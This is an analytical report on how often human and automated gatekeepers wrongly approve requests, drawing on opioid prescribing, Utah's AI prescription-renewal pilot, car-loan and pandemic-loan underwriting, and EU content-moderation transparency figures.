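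Overdose deaths in Florida fell 17%, from 3,201 in 2010 to 2,666 in 2012, and the death rate from oxycodone fell 52%. The manufacturer of OxyContin, a leading brand of oxycodone, also made its tablets harder to crush in August 2010, which may have contributed. A 2016 study by Alene Kennedy-Hendricks and co-authors compared Florida with North Carolina to account for some national changes of this kind, and estimated that the crackdown prevented about 1,000 deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months. That estimate leaves out any deaths among patients who switched to heroin.

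Ordinary prescribing changed much less. A 2015 study by Lainie Rutkow and co-authors compared pharmacy records in Florida and Georgia and found that, after a year, Florida's laws had reduced opioid prescriptions by 1.4% and total opioid volume by 2.5%. The reductions came from the prescribers and patients who had prescribed or used the most opioids beforehand. Florida therefore cut the most dangerous supply without making its typical doctor much stricter.

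To address this problem, the state needed to find the few prescribers whose records looked unlike everyone else's and stop them from practising. An average leak rate would have been a poor guide. A stricter refusal threshold for every doctor would have turned away many patients in pain, and pill-mill owners would probably have ignored it.

### What happens when a patient asks for a drug by name

Honest doctors also grant requests for treatments they would not have thought of themselves. Richard Kravitz and co-authors measured this in a study published in 2005. They trained actors to play patients with major depression or an adjustment disorder, a milder and usually temporary reaction to stress for which the evidence for antidepressants is much weaker. The actors made 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which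 patients were actors.

The researchers randomly assigned each actor to ask for Paxil (a brand of antidepressant), ask more generally about medicine, or make no request. The table shows how often doctors prescribed any antidepressant.

| Request | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| None | 31% | 10% |

When patients asked for Paxil by name, doctors were as likely to prescribe an antidepressant for adjustment disorder, the milder condition, as for major depression. Prescribing for adjustment disorder was questionable but did not clearly break a rule, so counting every such prescription as a leak is probably too strict. That count would put the leak rate at 55% among patients who asked for Paxil. The requests also did some good, because doctors often gave patients with major depression no antidepressant unless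 the patient brought up the subject.

In 2014, John McKinlay and co-authors showed 192 primary care doctors a video of an actor with symptoms of sciatica, a nerve pain that runs down the leg, and asked how they would treat the patient. About 20% chose the opioid oxycodone if the patient asked for it, compared with 1% if the patient made no specific request. Doctors watching a video know that no real patient will be harmed or helped, so their answers may differ from what they do in a clinic. The comparison is still informative because the researchers changed only the request between the two versions.

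Both experiments measure how a patient's words affect prescribing, which prescription records cannot show because they do not include what the patient said. The experiments suggest that a test of an AI prescriber should vary the wording of a request while keeping the medical facts the same. If the AI's answers change as much as the doctors' did, a drug seeker can exploit it by learning what to say.

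### How the Utah pilot works

The AI system in Utah makes a narrower decision than the doctors in those experiments. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the medicine. The system can't start a new medicine or change a dose. It also can't renew controlled drugs, including opioids such as oxycodone and sedatives such as Xanax.

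A patient first proves their identity through an outside company, partly to stop people from opening several accounts to get several refills. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks that the name matches. It also searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and escalates the request if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. These checks serve some of the same purposes as a monitoring programme.

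The system next asks whether the medicine is working and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. It also checks for allergies and harmful combinations with other drugs. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. It sends a case to a physician if the case is complicated, the information conflicts or there are signs of a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a physician any renewal that worries them.

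Physician review becomes lighter in stages:

| Phase | Renewals covered | Review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | A physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | A physician checks every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Later accounts differ from this plan. Nonalgorithmic reports that the 250 and 1,000 apply to requests in each group of medicines, which would mean much more review. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would mean much less.

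Reviewers would find leaks slowly in the third phase if the pilot stayed at its current size. The AI completed fewer than 600 requests in the first nine months of 2026, or at most about 67 a month, so reviewers would check no more than seven a month. If 2% of renewals were leaks, they would find about one every seven months.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report the AI's approval rate, how often physicians agree with the AI, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it does not set a pass mark for any of these. The monthly reports must show how often physicians agree with denials as well as approvals, and an evaluator needs both to estimate a leak rate.

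### Results and outside scrutiny

In its application, Doctronic relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those consultations were about new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of whether the AI can recognize when an old prescription has become unsafe.

The pilot tested that decision directly in its first five months. TechTarget, citing the state's data sheet, reported agreement rates of 91% for recommended renewals and 69% for escalations. Together, these give a rate of about 85% across all cases.

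The state's assessment of safety has been cautiously favourable. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That judgement doesn't establish how the system would handle people who set out to deceive it.

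According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for a board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks. The slides also mention an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug from the approved list. The evaluation answers one criticism in a March commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, that nobody planned to evaluate the system independently after launch. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises the commentary.

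The AI completed about a quarter of the 2,317 requests from January to September, though it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The total may include requests that patients abandoned or that failed the identity check before the AI made a recommendation, which would lower the completion rate. The system may also have become more cautious. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a count of requests at each step.

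According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic has also said that its results show no adverse events. Zero events in fewer than 600 completed renewals would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.5%, by the rule of three described earlier. The agreement requires the company to report only the harm it learns of, and a patient who falls ill weeks later may not connect the illness with the renewal. When a physician approved the renewal first, the record reflects the physician's decision as well as the AI's.

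The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that patients who keep refilling without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The figures above would not reveal this problem. Such a renewal is correct if the rule is to renew whenever nothing seems to have changed, but it is a wrongful approval if the rule is that a clinician should reconsider the treatment first. Anyone comparing the AI with doctors has to settle which rule applies before counting errors.

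Utah has continued to expand the programme with three further pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new services include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

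The state has also drafted a law that defines meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient received it, and have the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time would not count. Under that definition, only the first phase of the Doctronic pilot could include meaningful review. The later phases could continue only under a special agreement with the state, like the current one.

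### Why agreement is not a comparison with doctors

A high agreement rate between the AI and the reviewers does not measure how often either of them is wrong. If a doctor and an AI system both approved every request, they would agree 100% of the time and approve every request that should have been refused.

Matching the rate at which doctors agree with each other doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewal requests are bad. Two doctors each grant 40% of the bad requests and refuse 5% of the legitimate ones, while an AI system grants 80% of the bad requests and refuses 1% of the legitimate ones. If they all make their errors independently, the results are:

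| Pair | Agree on bad requests | Agree on legitimate requests | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and doctor | 26 of 50 | 860 of 950 | 89% |
| Doctor and AI | 22 of 50 | 894 of 950 | 92% |

The AI approves bad requests twice as often as the doctors do, yet it agrees with each doctor more often than the doctors agree with each other. This is because legitimate requests are so common that approving nearly all of them increases the AI's agreement with the doctors more than approving bad ones reduces it.

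The pilot's review process could also have raised agreement between the physicians and the AI, for the reasons given earlier about second reviews. The physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, and they may have leaned towards its recommendation because they could see it.

Physicians checking an AI system in a closely watched pilot may be more careful than a doctor clearing a queue of refill requests at the end of the day. The AI would replace the doctor handling refills, so a parity standard needs that doctor's error rate, which the state's May memorandum did not include.

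An evaluator could compare the AI's leak rate and false refusal rate with those of doctors by giving both the same requests, with the doctors working under their usual conditions and neither side seeing the other's answers. A separate panel with full medical records would then decide which requests were bad. Bad renewals may be uncommon, so the evaluator should add invented ones, such as a patient whose kidney function has worsened or who is already getting the medicine elsewhere. The evaluators Utah has brought in could run this test, but only checking that Doctronic reported its agreement figures correctly would not measure these error rates.

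Even that comparison would be weak evidence about leaks from pill mills and doctor shopping. The pilot excludes the drugs involved, and people have much less reason to lie to get a blood pressure tablet than to get oxycodone. The AI also only renews existing prescriptions, so a human has already made the riskier first decision. A low leak rate in Utah would therefore be evidence about routine renewals for mostly honest patients, and a regulator could not apply it to controlled drugs.

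Pill mills also prescribed improperly because their owners wanted them to, which no test of medical judgement would detect. The closest AI equivalent would be a company that earned money from each prescription and set its refusal threshold so high that almost everyone passed. Florida's problem showed up in dispensing data, and a regulator could similarly compare the volume and mix of drugs that each AI service approves with those of other prescribers. The regulator would also need to know when the company changes the threshold, since a service that passed its tests could become much more lenient the next day.

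## Loans: what human and automated underwriters let through

Prescribers and lenders must both decide whether to believe the person asking, but lenders must also predict whether an honest applicant will be able to repay. An underwriter can therefore wrongly approve either an honest applicant whose income, debts or credit history fall outside the lender's limits, or someone who has lied about their identity, their earnings or whether their business exists.

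Underwriters can approve a bad loan because they misjudge credit risk or because they fail to detect deception. A lender can learn about credit risk from thousands of old loans, because certain combinations of income, debt and payment history tend to end in default. But fraudsters fill in the form with figures chosen to look safe.

A single leak rate can hide a large difference between honest applicants who are too risky and fraudsters. Suppose 45 of the 50 bad requests in the earlier example come from the first group and 5 from the second.

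| | Too risky but granted | Fraudulent but granted | Combined leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 9 of 45 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 20% |
| Automated underwriter | 6 of 45 (13%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 20% |

The automated underwriter would meet a parity standard based on the combined rate, even though it approves four times as many fraudsters. The lender would probably also lose more money, because a struggling borrower usually makes some payments and a fraudster may make none.

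### A randomised experiment in car lending

The best evidence on credit risk comes from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a study of a large American car lender that introduced an automated underwriter in 2013 alongside its human ones. The lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 slides, it assigned about 2 million applications this way and made about 140,000 loans. It refused the rest or lost them to rivals, because car dealers collect bids from several lenders.

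About 21.9% of the machine's loans defaulted, compared with 23.5% of the human underwriters' loans, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Profit was 29.1% of the money invested, up from 26.4% with the human underwriters, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's loans had slightly higher interest rates, which explains some of the extra profit but not the lower default rate, since higher rates make loans harder to repay.

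The machine was much simpler than a modern AI system. In the article's online appendix, Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation that weighs a borrower's risk factors, with weights from a statistical regression. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few tiers. The appendix also breaks down the machine's profit advantage, in percentage points, by type of borrower:

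| Credit score | High debts relative to income | Medium debts | Low debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The machine's advantage over human underwriters was largest for the riskiest borrowers. It was also larger for complex loans, meaning those whose outcomes were hardest to predict from the lender's older records. The humans' results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's stayed fairly steady.

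Some of the human shortfall came from incentives. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of the study, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The lender required a higher interest rate on risky loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, which made a bid less likely to win. Human underwriters approved unusually many loans just below that line, and the machine's advantage in defaults within three years was 8 percentage points larger there than on nearby loans. The lender might have improved its underwriters' results by changing how it paid them, so matching those results would be a fairly low bar.

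These default rates are not leak rates, because a default does not show that the underwriter broke a rule. The lender charged an average interest rate of about 19% and expected many borrowers to default. The selective labels problem also applies, because the lender saw outcomes for only about 7% of applications. Indarte points out that data on rejected applicants would have made the experiment more convincing. But the machine and the people made roughly equal numbers of loans from similar pools of applicants, so the machine did not get its lower default rate simply by lending to far fewer people.

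The experiment also reveals little about deception. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), an early draft of the study, explains that the lender verified borrowers' details in the days after the dealer accepted its bid, so a false payslip might get past either kind of underwriter and be caught at this later step.

### What the pandemic did to automated underwriting

All the loans in that experiment predate the Covid-19 pandemic. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined American car loans made between 2018 and 2022 to see whether automated underwriting held up when conditions changed. Most lenders use software to decide the clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a person, so human underwriters start with riskier borrowers. Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender abruptly became more likely to let software decide, and found such cutoffs at Nissan Finance and Volkswagen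 Financial Services. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are otherwise much alike.

Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human decisions near the cutoffs for loans made before the pandemic. For loans made after it began, the default rate within 36 months for automated decisions rose by 14.3 percentage points relative to that for human decisions.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans near the cutoffs defaulted within 36 months. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an automated decision by less than 10 percentage points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults, along with any noise, more than tenfold. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 26 points. The estimate for the years before the pandemic is just as imprecise and doesn't rule out a gap of 10 points in either direction.

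Khoei also compared whole lenders, using about 4.5 million loans. At lenders that relied entirely on software, defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used both software and people. This figure is more plausible, although the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways. The increase was largest among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores. Jansen and colleagues, studying calmer years, had found that the machine's advantage was largest among similarly risky borrowers.

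Automated underwriting got worse relative to human underwriting, though it may not have got worse in absolute terms. Among borrowers near the cutoffs whose loans were made before the pandemic, 1.8% of those above and 2.5% of those below defaulted within 24 months. The average for the whole period was 1.4%, so the default rate must have fallen afterwards. A lender that tracked only its own default rate could therefore have missed the decline relative to human underwriters.

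Khoei argues that payment holidays and government support raised credit scores without making borrowers safer. Human underwriters could discount an inflated score or worry about an applicant whose industry was laying people off, but software trained on older loans could not. After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger relative to the value of the car than human-approved ones, which fits this account. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with newer data, though Khoei did not observe them doing so.

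Lenders with human underwriters moved only about 2.6 percentage points of their loans from software to people. Khoei suggests that existing staff had no spare capacity and that new staff took too long to hire and train. An organisation that plans to escalate more cases in a crisis therefore needs enough trained people before it starts.

A sudden change can make a measured leak rate wrong even if nobody alters the system. In the first example, the gatekeeper refused every request with a risk score over 60 and leaked 10 of 50 bad ones. Suppose healthier-looking credit records lower every applicant's risk score by 15 points. With the threshold still at 60, the gatekeeper will now grant requests that would previously have scored up to 75, and leaks will rise to 22 of 50, or 44%.

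The human baseline can shift as well, because people also rely on credit scores. A fair comparison needs both error rates from the same period, and the operator has to keep measuring them after release. If the automated system passed its test in a calm year, the result is weak evidence of how it would compare with people in a recession.

### Fraud in pandemic loans

The US Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses $793 billion between April 2020 and May 2021 to help them keep paying their staff. The government forgave loans if borrowers met its conditions and took the loss if a loan went bad. Private lenders handled the applications for a fee. They had little reason to predict who could repay, so their main task as gatekeepers was to check that the business and its payroll were real.

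Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared traditional banks with fintech lenders, which work mostly online and rely heavily on software. They used four main indicators of a false application:

- The company was missing from state business registers, had dissolved before the loan, or had registered too late to qualify.
- Several loans went to the same home address.
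- The loan implied pay per employee of more than three times the local average for that industry.
- The borrower had claimed at least three more employees when applying to another relief programme, which paid $1,000 for each one.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan's 2021 draft describes one modest house in suburban Chicago that received 14 loans, each for a business that supposedly supported ten jobs. The owner had registered 13 of the companies shortly before the loans came through.

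At least one indicator appeared in 12% of all loans and 23% of those from online lenders, according to *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an account from Griffin and Kruger's business school, Texas McCombs. It puts the online rate at three times the bank rate, which implies roughly 8% for banks. The 2021 draft gave higher figures, 31.4% for online lenders and 11.6% for banks.

Suspicious lending by online lenders in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme. Griffin told a congressional subcommittee that the rate reached 25.0% in the programme's last month (*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*). Online lenders' share of loans rose from less than 5% in the first round to more than 80% by May 2021. The lenders with the worst early records increased both their lending and their share of suspicious loans.

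### How much the fraud figures prove

Griffin acknowledges that a loan can have an indicator without being fraudulent. A real company may be missing from a register search because someone misspelled its name, and two honest people may run businesses from one house. But simple errors should be scattered at random across loans and lenders, whereas in the 2021 draft, loans with one indicator were more likely to have others, and nine of the ten worst lenders on each of the four indicators were online lenders.

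The researchers also checked their results against seven other measures. Borrowers from online lenders were more than 3.4 times as likely to have a felony record. In downtown Chicago, 938 loans of $20,000 each went to supposed crop farms. Griffin accepts that the indicators flag some honest borrowers, but argues that they miss many dishonest ones because they rely only on public data.

Online lenders also served different borrowers from banks. Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program* objected that online lenders reached many minority-owned firms, and that only 30% of their loans went to existing clients, compared with over 90% at large banks. Griffin and colleagues had already tried to allow for such differences in the 2021 draft by comparing loans of similar size in the same area, industry and type of business. Where the pay indicator could apply, it flagged 47.8%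 of online loans and 10.2% of bank loans, a gap of almost 38 percentage points. The adjustments reduced this gap to 9.4 points, so differences between borrowers explained about three-quarters of it.

Even the adjusted figures are shares of granted loans, not leak rates, because nobody outside the lenders knows how many fraudulent applications each one refused. Suppose a bank and an online lender each receive 1,000 applications, refuse half of the fraudulent ones and grant all the honest ones. If 150 of the bank's applications are fraudulent, 75 get through and make up 8% of its loans. If 370 of the online lender's are fraudulent, 185 get through and make up 23% of its loans. Both lenders have a leak rate of 50%, but the fraudulent shares of their loans differ as much as the real lenders' did.

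Fraudsters may well have preferred certain online lenders. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024, *Is Fraud Contagious?*) matched members of public social media groups to loan records and found that members tended to use the online lender their group discussed most. Those lenders may have attracted more fraud because word had spread that they were lenient. In that case, a lender's high share of suspicious loans reflects both its weak screening and how many fraudsters that screening attracted.

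Incentives also make the figures hard to interpret. Lenders collected fees of up to 5% of the loan, and more on small loans, while the government bore the losses. Texas McCombs quotes Kruger as saying "You shouldn't have a middleman who doesn't have any exposure" to whether fraud is taking place. Some people defended the lenders by saying the programme was meant to get money out quickly. Griffin replied that if haste were the cause, fraud should have been worst in the first weeks, but it was much worse in 2021, when the loans were less urgent.

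Automation alone does not explain the gap either. Square and Intuit, two online lenders with many existing customers, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, and Griffin concluded that online lending itself was not the problem. These lenders already had information about many applicants, while a new lender often had little beyond the application form. *Is Fraud Contagious?* cites a separate study which found that stricter document requirements for 2021 loans above $150,000 also reduced fraud, without unduly burdening borrowers.

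The government did not necessarily do better when it lent the money itself. The Small Business Administration ran a companion programme directly, and its inspector general judged 33% of the programme's money potentially fraudulent. That figure is not directly comparable with the 23% for online lenders, because it is based on different indicators and counts dollars instead of loans.

The evidence that automation handles ordinary credit risk better than people do is stronger than the evidence that it handles deception worse. The car-loan experiment compared people with a machine directly, while the pandemic-loan study compared types of lender that also differed in their customers, their records and how hard they tried to catch fraud. The pandemic-loan study does show that automated lending can grow quickly while letting through a great deal of apparent fraud. An automated underwriter could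 plausibly predict repayment better than people and still do worse against liars, because a good prediction from false information is of no use. A lender replacing its underwriters with an automated system should set separate limits for defaults and fraud, and should not let a lower default rate offset a rise in fraud.

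## Content moderation: errors by people and by machines

In content moderation, a leak is a post that breaks the platform's rules and stays up, and a false refusal is a permitted post that the platform takes down. A lender eventually learns about many of its bad approvals because borrowers stop paying, but a social media platform often doesn't find out about a leak, because people who see the post may scroll past it, enjoy it or not know the rule.

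Platforms also usually publish posts before anyone checks them, and moderators see only the small share that software or other users flag. A leak can therefore happen because nobody looked at the post, or because a moderator looked and wrongly left it up. An AI system that scans every post may prevent many leaks of the first kind even if its judgement is no better than a moderator's.

### What the platforms reported for late 2025

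The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that platforms now have to use a common template, whereas formats and categories used to vary between services. The largest platforms first used the template for the second half of 2025. The Facebook and YouTube figures quoted earlier come from these reports. The table gives all the figures for automated moderation that Trujillo and colleagues collected, with recall converted into a leak rate in the last column.

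| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 48% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 27% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 13% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 7% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 5% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 6.2% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 1.4% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 99.85% |
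| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 0.04% |

YouTube's accuracy and recall for user content look contradictory, but exactly one mix of posts fits all three of its numbers, with about 1.1% of posts breaking the rules. For 10 million posts, the results would be:

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 162 | 107,975 (leaks) | 108,137 |
| Permitted posts | 26 (false refusals) | 9,891,837 | 9,891,863 |

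The system makes about 108,000 mistakes in 10 million decisions, which is an accuracy of 98.9%. Accuracy would also be 98.9% if YouTube switched the system off and removed nothing.

YouTube's recall figure of 0.0015 probably isn't the share of all violations that its software catches. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its rules. If software took even half of those, a recall of 0.0015 would mean that users had posted more than 8 billion violating items in six months, out of roughly 800 billion in total. By comparison, Meta says that users worldwide post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter.

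### Why the figures are hard to compare

The same arithmetic can be used to check the other platforms. If a share *p* of the items breaks the rules, the leaks make up *p* × (1 − recall) of all items, and the wrong removals make up *p* × recall × (1/precision − 1). Together they must equal one minus accuracy, so:

p = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall/precision)

Allowing for rounding, *p* is at most about 1% for Facebook and 2% for Instagram, which is plausible for a sample of everything people post. It is about 75% for Pinterest and X, and 96% for TikTok. Those platforms can't have tested their software on ordinary posts, because almost all of those are harmless. They probably used posts that people or software had already flagged as suspicious, which would leave out most of the violations that nobody noticed.

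Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy are inconsistent. The first two allow for mistakes on at most 11% of items, but the accuracy figure implies mistakes on 16%. Snapchat may have averaged each figure separately across countries or systems.

TikTok's recall of 0.938 appears to measure the share of removed violations that its software removed. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the same six months, and that its automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review. The matching figures suggest that TikTok divided the violations its software removed by the total that software and people removed. Violations that both missed would not affect the result. If another 50 million violating items had stayed up unnoticed, then, ignoring wrong removals, the software would have caught about 65% of violations and the platform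 as a whole would have missed 31%, but TikTok would still report 93.8%.

TikTok's reported accuracy also fell sharply. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* gives it as 99.1% for the second half of 2024, compared with 91.8% a year later under the new template. The apparent ninefold rise in the error rate more likely reflects a change in the calculation than an increase in errors.

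Even if two platforms used the same calculation, they would apply different rules. Maynard points out in *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* that the law lists categories such as hate speech but leaves each platform to decide what belongs in them. A platform with a narrow definition may have an easier job and higher recall.

Outsiders can also do little to check the numbers. The largest platforms must undergo independent audits, but *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports of nineteen platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors could verify transparency data. The figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking platforms, but they are more useful for following one platform over time if it keeps the same method.

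### The missing human figures

All the figures in the first table describe software. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets out the template, requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for content that automated systems remove. The largest platforms must also report the number of human moderators and their languages, qualifications, training and support. Under the instructions, a platform "may also provide" information on how accurate its human reviewers are. Platforms therefore don't have to report the human baseline that a parity standard needs, and most of it remains unpublished.

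Outsiders can't use the EU's public database of moderation decisions to compare human and automated errors, because platforms don't reliably label which decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports, but Trujillo and colleagues found that neither marked any decision in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all of its entries as free of automation. The researchers considered this implausible because X had acted on nearly all of those posts on the day they appeared.

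In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist, criticizes the DSA for mostly requiring counts of what a platform did, such as removals and appeals, rather than measures such as precision and recall, which need a person to judge whether the platform was right. Davy acknowledges one exception, a duty to publish "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, but considers the information that platforms had published under it essentially meaningless.

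Davy also writes that the regulation behind the template did not touch on the definitions of the metrics, which seems to contradict the precision and recall figures above. This account of the template is incomplete, because the regulation had named accuracy, precision and recall in November 2024. The law itself says only "indicators of accuracy", and Davy was writing in January 2026, before any platform had published a report in the new format.

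The template still does not specify which posts a platform should test its software on or who decides the right answers. The article *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* had identified both gaps in the law while arguing that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. The platforms' incompatible results suggest that naming the measures was not enough. Davy's criticism also still fully applies to human moderators.

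Meta has gone a little further than the law requires. It first published its worldwide precision (the share of its removals that were correct) in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, though Meta calculates that it wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 items posted.

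These worldwide figures are lower than the 96% and 97% that Meta reported for automated removals in the EU. The gap is only weak evidence that Meta's human moderators make more wrong removals than its software, because the figures cover different regions and slightly different periods, and Meta may have sampled them differently. Neither set of figures measures leaks, because both measure precision.

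### What appeals can show

Appeals are the most visible evidence of moderation errors. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. These reversals are strong evidence that platforms make a very large number of mistakes. The error rate across all decisions may differ from 30%, because people choose which decisions to appeal.

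Two very different platforms could have the same reversal rate. Suppose each removes 1,000 posts and handles every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed users who appeal | 30% | 10% |
| Correctly removed users who appeal | 8% | 16% |
| Appeals | 102 | 136 |
| Reversals | 30 (29%) | 40 (29%) |

Platform A's users mostly appeal when they have a good case. On Platform B, honest users tend to give up, while spammers routinely appeal. Platform B makes four times as many wrong removals as Platform A, but the two have the same reversal rate.

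A change in appeals can still be informative. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta had probably started to remove more permitted posts, though the figures can't show how many. Independent experts whom Facebook commissioned in 2019 recommended publishing reversal rates, but warned that "they should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". They also asked Facebook to publish precision and recall for human and automated decisions.

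Appeals reveal fewer leaks than false refusals. A platform normally tells users when it removes their posts, but a leak leads to an appeal only if somebody reports the post, learns that the platform has left it up and objects.

Some of those cases reach independent bodies set up by law to settle disputes between users and platforms. The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre's staff could review the content in 2,907 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform never supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting those defaults as platform errors would give an overall error rate of 88%.

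The centre judges whether each decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any human rights exceptions to them. Its results differed considerably by subject:

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
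| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

For hate speech that platforms had left up, the overturn rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. By contrast, the figures for restricted goods suggest that platforms are too strict there, although there were only 19 cases.

None of these percentages is a leak rate. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 reviewed cases in which a platform had left content up, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. Such groups look for posts that clearly break the rules, partly to document a pattern. In one batch, about racist comments on Instagram after a football match, the centre had overturned all 20 decisions it had reviewed. The cases show that reported posts can stay up despite breaking a platform's rules, at least in the centre's opinion, but they don't show how often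 that happens among all reported posts.

The totals also combine decisions by people and by software. To measure the human leak rate alone, a platform could run a blind second review of a random sample of its moderators' decisions.

### Companies' tests of AI against their moderators

In late 2025, Meta reported that large language models had outperformed both its older software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. In March, Meta (2026) announced that newer AI systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

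These results are encouraging, but a regulator can't calculate a leak rate from them. Suppose there were 100 posts soliciting sex, and the AI caught twice as many as the review teams. If the teams caught 20, the leak rate would have fallen from 80% to 60%. If they caught 45, it would have fallen from 55% to 10%. A 60% fall in mistakes is also hard to interpret without the starting rate or a definition of a mistake.

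Meta doesn't explain whether the review teams and the AI judged the same posts. If the AI scanned everything while the review teams worked through a queue of reports, much of its advantage may have come from seeing more posts. That would still benefit users, but it would not show that the AI makes better decisions about a given post, which matters if Meta then gives it the review teams' queue. The matched tests in a later section address this problem.

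Meta plans to introduce new AI systems over the next few years, "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods", and to rely less on outside moderation companies. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied moderators. Meta's condition is stricter than parity, but the company sets the test and decides whether its systems pass. Its current methods also include a great deal of software, so an AI system could outperform them without anyone knowing how it compares with a careful person. People will still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account closures and reports to the police.

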